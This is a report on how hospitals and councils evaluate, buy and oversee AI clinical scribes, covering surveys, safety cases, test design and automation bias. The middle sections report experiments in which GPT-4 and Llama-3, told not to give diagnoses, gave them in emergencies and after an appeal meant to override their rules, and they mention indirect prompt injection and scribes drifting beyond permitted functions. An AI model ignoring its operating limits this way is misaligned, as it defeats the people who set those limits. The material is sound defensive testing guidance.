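The best figures on local evaluation come from the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports on a survey that the American Hospital Association sent to the chief executive of every US hospital between April and September 2024. The questions concerned predictive AI, which calculates risk scores or sorts patients into groups. The response rate was 51% among non-federal acute hospitals, and the analysts weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that responded and those that did not. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. The table covers only those users, and the 2024 sample included 1,587 of them.

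| What hospitals evaluated | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Hospitals were checking more of their models than a year earlier, but 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy, and about 3% said that nobody had. Each hospital reported on its own work, usually through its chief information officer, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a careful study to a look at the supplier's figures. None of the three measures covers whether clinicians caught the software's mistakes.

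The figures are lower for checks that use a hospital's own data. A *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to MedTech Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local evaluation was more common among hospitals that built their own models. The researchers think this is because building and evaluating a model take similar expertise. A hospital that buys a model because it lacks that expertise would therefore also be less able to check it.

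These results don't cover generative AI, including AI scribes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the same 2024 survey already used generative AI in their electronic records and another 24.7% planned to within a year. A hospital that can test a risk score against its patients' later outcomes may have no established way to test an AI-generated summary.

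Oskrochi and colleagues measured something similar in England, which has no equivalent survey. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and regional boards, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had safety case reports under DCB0129 and DCB0160. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave figures that added up to 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that uses it.

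Among deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had both safety case reports, 13.3% had one and 70.1% had neither (the published figures total slightly more than 100%). In the median organisation, about a quarter of the technologies had both. Only three organisations had completed their own safety case (DCB0160) for every technology they used, while 12 had obtained the supplier's (DCB0129) for every one.

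These results cover all digital tools, not just AI, and trusts clearly counted them in different ways: one reported 1,115, while three reported three each. A trust might also have assessed a tool but been unable to find the report, though the gap is too large to be explained by poor filing alone. The researchers checked whether a report existed, not how good it was, so a hazard log with "clinician review" on every line would have counted as full assurance.

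### Can purchasing take the place of regulation?

These figures support the argument of the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, that "with insufficient state capacity there can be no effective regulation of AI procurement". If governments rely on public purchasers to make AI safe, the purchasers need people who can question a supplier's claims, draft the right contract terms and enforce them later. He cites the UK's National Audit Office, which found that government has too few people with digital commercial skills and awards digital contracts without enough preparation. He thinks local authorities are in an especially difficult position.

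Sanchez-Graells does not think better templates would solve this. He calls the EU's model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI "definitely not an adequate tool". Even an excellent clause on access to logs achieves nothing if nobody at the council has time to read them. He wants a dedicated authority to oversee the public sector's use of AI, temporary rules while governments invest in data and skills, and slower adoption in the meantime. NHS England, however, says its planning framework directs NHS organisations to deploy ambient voice technology "at pace".

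Purchasing is useful because buyers can require more than the law does, and can do so sooner. No law discussed so far sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but a trust could add one to a tender now. Buyers can also ban functions that are legal, as the trust and the council did with eligibility for care. A regulator probably should not try to write rules that specific for every clinic and care home, and would struggle to do so.

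When NHS England made class I registration a condition of joining its registry, it asked some suppliers for something the law did not require, according to the MHRA's later account. Suppliers complied quickly because they wanted to sell to the NHS. But if York is right that quality systems were rushed, many produced the paperwork without doing much of the safety work it was meant to represent. A demand for measured results would have been harder to meet this way, although someone would have had to check the measurements.

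That pressure also required a national body. A single trust has less bargaining power, particularly if it buys a scribe from the company that already runs its patient records, and a care home with thirty residents has almost none. The home could at least copy the terms a larger buyer had negotiated, if it could see them. Joshi and Cushnan recommend that NHS contracts be as open as possible, and warn that suppliers often use confidentiality clauses to prevent disclosure.

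## How can a purchaser test whether a system keeps to its permitted functions?

A contract can cap the rate of forbidden outputs, but someone has to measure the actual rate. The trust and the council need to know how often the invented scribe suggests a diagnosis, comments on eligibility for care or writes to a record without approval. They can't learn this from the supplier's documents, because a product built on a large language model can do many things that its maker never listed.

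### How a scribe goes beyond its permitted functions

A typical scribe of this kind gives a general-purpose language model a transcript and standing instructions for writing the note. The model could also write a diagnosis or a care plan from that transcript. Only the instructions and any checks the supplier has built around the model keep it to summaries. NHS England's suggested questions for suppliers point to several ways these limits could fail.

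Some products let staff type extra facts or requests, which a nurse might use to shorten a letter or add something she saw but did not say aloud. She could also unknowingly ask for something outside the permitted functions. For example, the software may respond to "Make this more useful for the GP" by suggesting next steps, even though it sounds like a request about style. NHS England also asks whether users can edit drafts through a conversational interface or by speaking to the recording device. If the scribe accepts spoken edits, the purchaser should check whether a relative's remark could change the note.

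Templates also act as instructions. A heading such as "Impression" can prompt the model to write an impression even if the nurse expressed none during the visit.

A scribe that also reads the patient's record has more material to draw conclusions from. If the record contains a low haemoglobin result and the patient mentions feeling tired, the scribe may connect the two in its draft even though nobody in the room did. The model may also follow instructions contained in outside text, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. NHS England warns that attackers can use it to extract personal data.

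Sometimes the model adds an inference unprompted. NHS England suggests asking whether the product takes its summaries directly from the transcript ("extractive") or combines information to create new text ("abstractive"). An abstractive summary may read better, but it gives the model more opportunity to add inferences.

Finally, the supplier may add features. The MHRA notes that the flexible technology behind these products lets makers introduce more complex uses quickly. NHS England and the MHRA say in their joint letter that they expect scribes to start supporting actions such as ordering medicines or diagnostic tests. A scribe could therefore gain an ordering function within months of passing a test.

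### When an instruction is the only limit

The simplest way to restrict a language model is to tell it what not to do. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested how well this works with 2024 versions of two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in emergencies.

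The researchers then asked the models for advice in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each field, they began with a question about preventive care, moved on to an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and then added an appeal designed to get the model to set its rules aside. The models' answers vary, so the researchers ran each set of requests five times, each in a new session. They also repeated the procedure with a longer instruction containing 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance.

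The table shows the percentage of final responses that contained the kind of advice the instruction prohibited. Each percentage is based on 25 responses.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the appeal | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

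The 48 examples made no overall difference to the emergency results. The appeal was mostly unnecessary, since GPT-4 had already given forbidden advice every time in response to a plain request, and Llama-3 had done so about half the time. A purchaser can therefore learn a good deal from plain requests, without hiring anyone to invent tricks.

Weissman and colleagues reported that all the advice was clinically appropriate, so a reviewer looking only for mistakes would have found none, even where the model had broken its rules in every response.

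The percentages are weak evidence of how a scribe on sale in 2026 would behave. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Neither model was marketed for the task in the experiment, and the researchers did not try other wordings of the instructions. They also chose emergencies, where refusing to help might itself be harmful. Advice from a scribe is harder to justify, because a scribe's function is to record the conversation.

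### What happened when a supplier added checks

More recent figures exist for TORTUS, the marketed scribe mentioned earlier as a self-declared class I device. It was one of seven candidates in the second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. Its maker, TORTUS AI, ran the tests and wrote up the results for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA advised on the approach but does not present the findings as its own policy.

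The company tested two checks. Its "Context Guardrail" examines what the clinician types into a free-text box and is meant to stop requests for diagnoses, treatment plans and other work outside the product's purpose. "The Shell" compares each piece of the draft note with the transcript and the typed context, removes or revises anything those sources do not support, and checks any revision again.

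TORTUS AI measured the effect of these checks by counting the notes that showed what it calls drift, meaning at least one unsupported statement that might lead to a diagnosis, change a prescription or otherwise affect a clinical decision. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged which notes had drifted. The company analysed 100 simulated consultations and 580 real ones.

| Checks switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
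|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulations, but had no statistically significant effect in real consultations when the company analysed the share of each note that had drifted. The company's explanation is plausible. It added extra text, including requests for a diagnosis, to the free-text box in every simulated consultation, whereas real clinicians used the box in only about 15% of theirs and rarely tried to misdirect the software. A purchaser that tests with provocative requests will learn how well the product resists them, but not how often users will make them.

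With both checks on, a fifth of real notes still contained drift, but the measure is broad. One simulated note included advice that nobody had given, to seek help if breathing got worse. Another stated that the patient had no known asbestos exposure at work, which the transcript did not support. Both are false records that might affect care, but neither is a suggested diagnosis. With both checks on, the language model classified drift as related to diagnosis in only 0.3% of simulated notes, to prescriptions in 1% and to other reasons in 12%. The 12% figure is higher than the 10% total for drift in the same notes, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

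The measure is also too narrow for the trust and the council, because it counts only unsupported statements. Suppose a social worker says during a visit that a man would probably qualify for home care, and the scribe's summary lists him as eligible. The transcript partly supports that entry, so The Shell might leave it in and the drift score might not count it, but the council would still regard it as a failure. A purchaser can use a supplier's figures to choose which products to test, but it has to score those products against its own list.

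### Choosing a control for each rule

Suppliers can enforce a limit in several ways, and the purchaser should find out which method enforces each rule. Delegates at an MHRA workshop suggested that the maker of a non-device product could publish a statement explaining why the product is not a device and what stops it from gaining extra functions. No law requires such a statement, but the trust and the council could ask for one and test each claim in it.

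| Control | How it works | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Standing text tells the model what not to produce. | The model does not follow it. | Run many varied cases and count the failures. |
| Output filter | A second check removes or blocks forbidden text. | It misses unusual wording, or removes something true. | Feed it drafts with known forbidden and permitted statements. |
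| Restricted format | The product accepts or produces only fixed fields and choices. | A free-text field remains, or the model picks a wrong option. | Inspect every field and try to enter or produce something else. |
| Removed permission | The scribe's account has no right to take the action. | Someone configures the account wrongly, or another route exists. | Attempt the action through every route and read the log. |

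Removing a permission is the strongest of these controls where it is possible, because it works whatever the model writes. If the scribe's account cannot file a note, no instruction from a user can make it file one. But permissions do not restrict the text the model produces, so they cannot stop a summary from stating that someone is eligible for care.

The invented purchase therefore needs a different mix for each rule. To enforce the ban on writing to a record without approval, the trust can remove the scribe's permission to do so. It cannot block the scribe from the record entirely, because NHS England treats integration with the electronic record as essential, partly to stop staff copying notes into the wrong patient's file. The trust could let the scribe's account save to a drafts folder and reserve filing for the nurse's login.

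The council could restrict the format by removing any template heading that could prompt a view on eligibility and switching off the free-text box. The scribe would still write summaries in ordinary sentences, so a filter should also check them for statements about eligibility. Diagnoses are harder to filter because a nurse may mention a patient's diabetes during a visit, and the filter has to keep that mention while blocking any condition that the model inferred.

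A filter can also be too strict. If it deletes a diagnosis that the nurse did state, it makes the record worse. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that users might lose interest in heavily restricted products and turn to general-purpose AI that has no such limits. A frustrated social worker could do the same with a chatbot on her phone, where the council has no control. The test should therefore count permitted statements that the product wrongly removes, as well as forbidden ones that it lets through.

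### Building and running the test

The trust and the council first turn the scribe's intended purpose and their own rules into a table. Each entry has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether the scribe has broken it.

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Speech from the visit; the patient's name and date of birth; approved templates | Typed instructions; uploaded documents; the rest of the patient's record |
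| Outputs | A transcript; a summary of what people said; a draft letter | A condition nobody named; a view on eligibility that the scribe adds or presents as its own finding; feedback on the nurse |
| Actions | Saving a draft for review | Filing a note, sending a letter or making a referral without approval |

Purchasers also need to decide how to count ambiguous wording before anyone sees a result. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought that "You may have this disease" was less like a medical device's output than "You have this disease". A purchaser need not accept that distinction. The trust could count it as a breach whenever the scribe adds a condition that nobody named, however cautiously it does so, because a nurse in a hurry may not notice the "may".

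Next, nurses and social workers write the test cases. Ordinary cases resemble a normal week's work, such as changing a dressing or discussing how someone manages the stairs. In borderline cases, the conversation could lead the system to produce a forbidden output, though nobody asks for one. For example, a patient might describe swollen ankles and breathlessness at night without anyone mentioning her heart. Or a daughter might insist that her father must qualify for carers because his neighbour does. The summary may record her opinion but must not present it as fact. In plainly out-of-scope cases, the user asks directly for a diagnosis or a decision on eligibility.

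The people who write the test cases should record in advance what the system's draft for each case may and may not contain. They should vary the speakers' accents, the noise in the room and the number of people talking. The supplier should not see the cases, or it could adjust the product to pass them. The purchaser should keep some cases back for testing later updates.

Public collections of simulated consultations could save some of this work. TORTUS AI used three of them, but reported that they are tidier than real encounters and over-represent infections. None appears to include a social worker's home visit, so the council would have to write most of its own cases.

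The trust then runs the cases on the exact version it intends to buy, with the same templates, settings and connection to the record. A result for one template may not hold for another. TORTUS AI left note templates out of its analysis because its customers had hundreds and it could not have collected enough data on each. A purchaser could approve five or six templates and test those.

Testers should start each run in a new session, so that text from one case cannot affect the next. They should record everything that appears on the screen, including anything the software later withdraws. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, Llama-3 sometimes displayed forbidden advice about preventive care and then quickly replaced it with an apology, but a nurse could have read the advice first. The zeros in the first row of their results cover only the final text.

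Two people score each draft without knowing which product, version or type of case it came from. Nurses look for diagnoses and social workers look for views on eligibility. They check each draft against the transcript to see whether somebody named a condition aloud. Mixing in some notes that people wrote helps stop the scorers from assuming that every note came from the software. A third person settles disagreements, and the purchaser should report how many there were. If the scorers often disagree, the rule probably needs clearer wording.

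A language model could sort the drafts first, as one did for TORTUS AI, and would be much cheaper. But the purchaser should have people score a sample of the drafts the model passes, as well as those it fails, because otherwise nobody will know what it misses.

IT staff test permissions separately, on a copy of the record system that contains no real patients. Using the scribe's own account, they try to file an unapproved note, send a letter and create a referral. They also test situations that designers may have overlooked, such as a draft that nobody opens for a day, a connection that fails halfway through saving, or an approval from someone without the authority to give it. The record system should block and log every attempt, and if even one succeeds, the control has failed. A few attempts by each route are usually enough because permissions, unlike a model's wording, do not vary from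 run to run.

The purchaser should repeat both sets of tests after each supplier update, and also after changing a template or connecting the scribe to more of the patient's record.

### What the numbers can prove

Suppose the trust writes 300 different scripts for nursing visits, and the scribe suggests no diagnoses in any of them. The scribe could still suggest one in another visit, but the trust can say with 95% confidence that this would happen in no more than about 1% of such visits. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 visits would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

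A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the trust would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which few purchasers could afford to run.

The council runs 400 scripts of its own, and in two of them the scribe states that the person is eligible for care, so the estimated failure rate is 0.5%. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to about 1.8%. A one-sided 95% bound, as used in the rule of three, gives an upper limit of about 1.6%. If the contract allows a failure rate of no more than 1%, the council has not shown that the system complies, because both upper limits are above 1%. To show compliance using the one-sided bound, it would need about 630 trials with no more than two failures.

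The council should decide before the test which of these figures the supplier has to meet. A supplier will prefer the estimate. The upper bound protects the council better, but it makes testing more expensive, and a good product could fail only because the test was too small.

The overall failure rate can also hide where the failures happened. Suppose the council's 400 scripts consisted of 200 ordinary cases, 150 borderline ones and 50 plainly out-of-scope ones, and both failures were borderline. The failure rate for borderline cases is then 1.3%, with an upper limit of nearly 5%. A team that often carries out complicated assessments should pay more attention to that figure than to the overall 0.5%.

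All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the trust had written only 30 scripts and run each one ten times, it would still have 300 results but far less information, because a script that produces a clean draft once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per script and *r* is how closely runs of the same script resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per script and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 results carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%.

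If every run of a script gave the same result, the trust would have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of nearly 10%. The trust cannot work out *r* from a test with no failures, so it is safer to count scripts rather than runs. Repeats can still find occasional failures, but if the trust has money for 300 runs, it will usually learn more from 300 different conversations.

The same problem arises after a supplier fixes a fault. If the council reruns the two scripts that failed and both now pass, it has learned only that the supplier fixed those two conversations. To find out whether the failure rate has fallen, it needs scripts that the supplier has not seen.

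Delegates at the MHRA workshop pointed out that even a low failure rate can affect many people. If staff produce 2,000 drafts a week, a failure rate of 1% means 20 forbidden outputs a week, or more than 1,000 a year. A system with that failure rate could still get the trust's perfect score on 300 scripts. The live rate may well be lower, because the test contains more awkward cases than a normal week does. It could be higher if real visits contain something the script writers did not think of.

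Whether 20 failures a week are acceptable depends on how serious they are. A sentence suggesting that the patient see her GP is a minor failure, but a summary that wrongly calls someone ineligible for care could leave that person without help with washing and dressing. The council might therefore accept a few failures of the first kind and none of the second, though no test of a practical size can prove that the second kind never happens.

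### What testing before purchase leaves out

Scripted tests cannot show how staff will use the scribe once they are familiar with it. A nurse may discover after three months that a certain phrase produces a fuller letter, and share the phrase with her colleagues. If the fuller letter includes treatment suggestions, the whole team may be using the scribe outside its permitted functions without intending to.

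Scripted conversations also lack some of the mess of real ones. Even if the trust puts two actors in a kitchen with the television on, they will tend to take turns speaking. TORTUS AI partly addresses this with a system that reruns real consultations with different checks switched on or off, without storing the patient data or changing what the clinician sees. A supplier with a similar system could offer to run it on a purchaser's own consultations during a pilot. The purchaser would still depend on the supplier's scoring unless its own staff could see some of the results, and it would need a legal basis for using patients' conversations this way.

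A test result applies only to the version and settings that the purchaser tested. It also does not show whether a human reviewer would catch the remaining failures. Finding that out requires a separate test of the reviewers.

Few care homes could write 300 scripts, and even a large trust might struggle to spare the staff. Several purchasers could share the work and agree to use the same templates. A small home could then rely on their tests of what the scribe writes, provided it buys the same version with the same settings. It would still have to test whether the scribe can carry out forbidden actions in the home's own record system, because another buyer's permissions may differ.

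## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

An AI scribe will sometimes put a false statement in a draft even when it keeps to its permitted functions, and a nurse or social worker then has to find it. In experiments, doctors did markedly worse when software gave them wrong advice than when it gave them sound advice, even after training in AI. The evidence on drafted notes is somewhat more encouraging, but there is less of it because few researchers have counted the errors that reviewers miss in ordinary work.

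### Where a review can fail

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on simulated medication histories in which a scribe recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg. The wrong strength would stay in the record unless a nurse realised that the figure needed checking, had the packet or a recording to check it against, noticed the difference, had the time and authority to change the draft, and changed it.

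Some errors are easier to spot than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, one clinic's account of its scribe, describes how the software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". The same clinic once caught a draft that advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer. A hurried reader could easily miss that error because the sentence reads like ordinary medical prose. Reviewers also become less watchful if the software rarely makes an obvious mistake. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this decline as well documented.

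A reviewer may have nothing reliable to check an AI scribe's draft note against. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and another repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, the first scribe repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language would have heard the same wrong version, so her memory of the visit would match the mistake in the note.

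Even with a good source to check against, a reviewer may not recognise an error. Omissions are particularly hard to spot. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six.

Staff also need time and authority. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues point out in *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) that teams usually oversee clinical decisions in hospitals, and that junior members may hesitate to share opinions, or even facts, with senior ones. For example, a junior nurse who spots an error in a note her manager has approved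 may say nothing.

Finally, she has to correct the error everywhere it appears. If the scribe drafts a note and a letter from the same recording and she corrects only the note, the GP will still receive a letter with the wrong strength.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is much older than chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the computer's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

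In a more controlled experiment in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating, with figures from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

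| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the product did not exist, and the researchers chose its errors and their frequency. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often they mislead radiologists at work.

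The closest recent experiment to a modern clinician's use of a chatbot took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. A randomly assigned half, the treatment group, was offered advice from the model with deliberate errors in three cases, while the control group was offered the model's advice unaltered. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups did so.

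Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers. According to the preprint of the results, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the control group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the treatment group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The treatment group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the control group.

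These doctors had about twelve minutes per case, knew about the weaknesses of language models and did not have to use one. A district nurse checking drafts in her car may have none of those advantages. The treatment group also received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the scores cover all six, the drop on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger than the average.

But the experiment had no group working without AI. The gap may have arisen partly because wrong advice misled some doctors and partly because good advice helped the control group. A third group working unaided would have separated these effects. The sample was also small, and the cases were fictional.

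In an earlier experiment, doctors seem to have failed in a different way, by gaining little from a language model's good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had access to a language model with doctors who used only conventional resources. The 50 participants had an hour to solve up to six cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A reviewer can make a system's output worse by rejecting what is right as well as by accepting what is wrong, so a test of reviewers needs to measure both.

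### Errors in drafted notes and messages

Errors in a draft note should be easier to catch than errors in diagnostic advice, because the reviewer was usually in the room and the note is supposed to record what happened there. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, reports that in one study of notes made by automatic speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition mainly converts words into text, which is easier to check than a summary.

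General practitioners who use AI scribes report that they often find errors to correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* describes a survey of UK GPs, 141 of whom were using the technology. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, 41% said they corrected nearly every document, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The GPs who made the fewest corrections may have better products or simpler patients, or they may be missing more errors. The survey cannot show which because, like the interviews with social workers, it does not capture errors that nobody noticed.

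The same GPs said errors were more common when several patients or carers were present, and when patients had complex medical histories. Both are typical of district nurses' home visits, so the trust should not assume that results from a consulting room will hold there.

Studies based on clinicians' own reports also can't show how many errors reviewers miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to help write 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors. Their evaluations can show what kinds of mistakes the product makes, but they leave out any errors the physicians didn't notice.

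*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. This is some evidence against blind acceptance, but it doesn't show that clinicians catch errors, since they might edit a draft's wording and still leave a wrong dose in it.

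Further reassurance comes from a randomised trial in real care, in which a chatbot assisted with patients' referrals from primary care to specialists. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. The result does suggest that doctors were not copying it wholesale. But comparing notes does not measure how many wrong statements doctors noticed, and the classifier could miss a few copied errors among thousands of ordinary sentences.

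### Does using AI weaken the skills that reviewers need?

Reviewers can recognise an error only if they still know what a correct answer looks like. Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine does it properly. A person who no longer does the task may also become worse at checking the machine's work.

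The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced such software and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods, so a change in the patients, or in how busy the doctors were, could explain part of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, therefore recommends interpreting the findings cautiously, while accepting that AI may change how doctors behave.

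In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
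|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better while they had the software. After it was removed, the researchers found no significant difference from either group's starting performance, adjusting for patients' characteristics. So using the software apparently had no lasting effect on the doctors' own skills, good or bad.

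Together the two studies leave the question open. The Norwegian study has the better design for answering it, because it compared each doctor's results with that same doctor's earlier results. But some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. The results are also compatible with a modest loss or gain, since inexperienced doctors' adjusted odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been anywhere from 21% lower to 34% higher than before.

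Neither study concerns writing, but a nurse who has used a scribe for three years might lose the habit of deciding during a visit what belongs in the record, and then be slower to notice what a draft omits. Trainees may never acquire that habit. Morgan and colleagues raise a related concern that automating part of a task may remove the experience people need to oversee it later. A trust could ask staff to write an occasional note without the scribe, which would keep them in practice and give the trust notes to compare with the drafts.

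### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In his view, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and often defer to it. The policies still make a flawed system seem safe, so a public body can adopt it and its supplier can sell it without fixing the flaws. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works.

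The EDPS agrees with much of this and warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying a defective algorithm. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the system's errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS concludes that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses".

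It still accepts that oversight can work and, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the person can intervene, has the information needed to judge the output, is free to override it, and intends to protect the people affected. Article 14 of the AI Act covers much of the first three and provides for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not cover their intentions.

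Employers shape reviewers' intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with welfare recipients' declared income and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. A trust that judges its AI scribe mainly by how many extra appointments it allows could create the same incentive on a smaller scale.

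Some experimental evidence suggests that reviewers do better when they are shown how reliable the AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors with AI training access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice. Three other language models produced the rating. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

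The gain is useful but possibly small, and the result comes from a preprint. The errors may also have been easy for the traffic light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them and the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the light could then show green beside it.

Explanations can improve or worsen reviewers' decisions. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) tested several formats for a language model's advice to radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of their study, reports that radiologists performed best with step-by-step reasoning, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a list of possible diagnoses. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and simple, easily understood explanations made wrong recommendations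 more harmful. Users may like an explanation that misleads them, so a purchaser should want evidence that a product's explanations help people reject its errors.

The EDPS also recommends changes to how staff work. They can record their own judgement before they see the software's. This works better for scans than for notes the software drafts, because there is no note to judge beforehand. Training can show staff real failures of the system, which research suggests reduces automation bias. For the most serious decisions, a second person can check without seeing the first person's answer. The check adds less protection if the second person knows that a senior colleague has approved the draft.

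These measures have limits. A traffic light, for example, would not correct the problems found in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes. In the study, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from AI. They were as likely to follow unfair recommendations as fair ones and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

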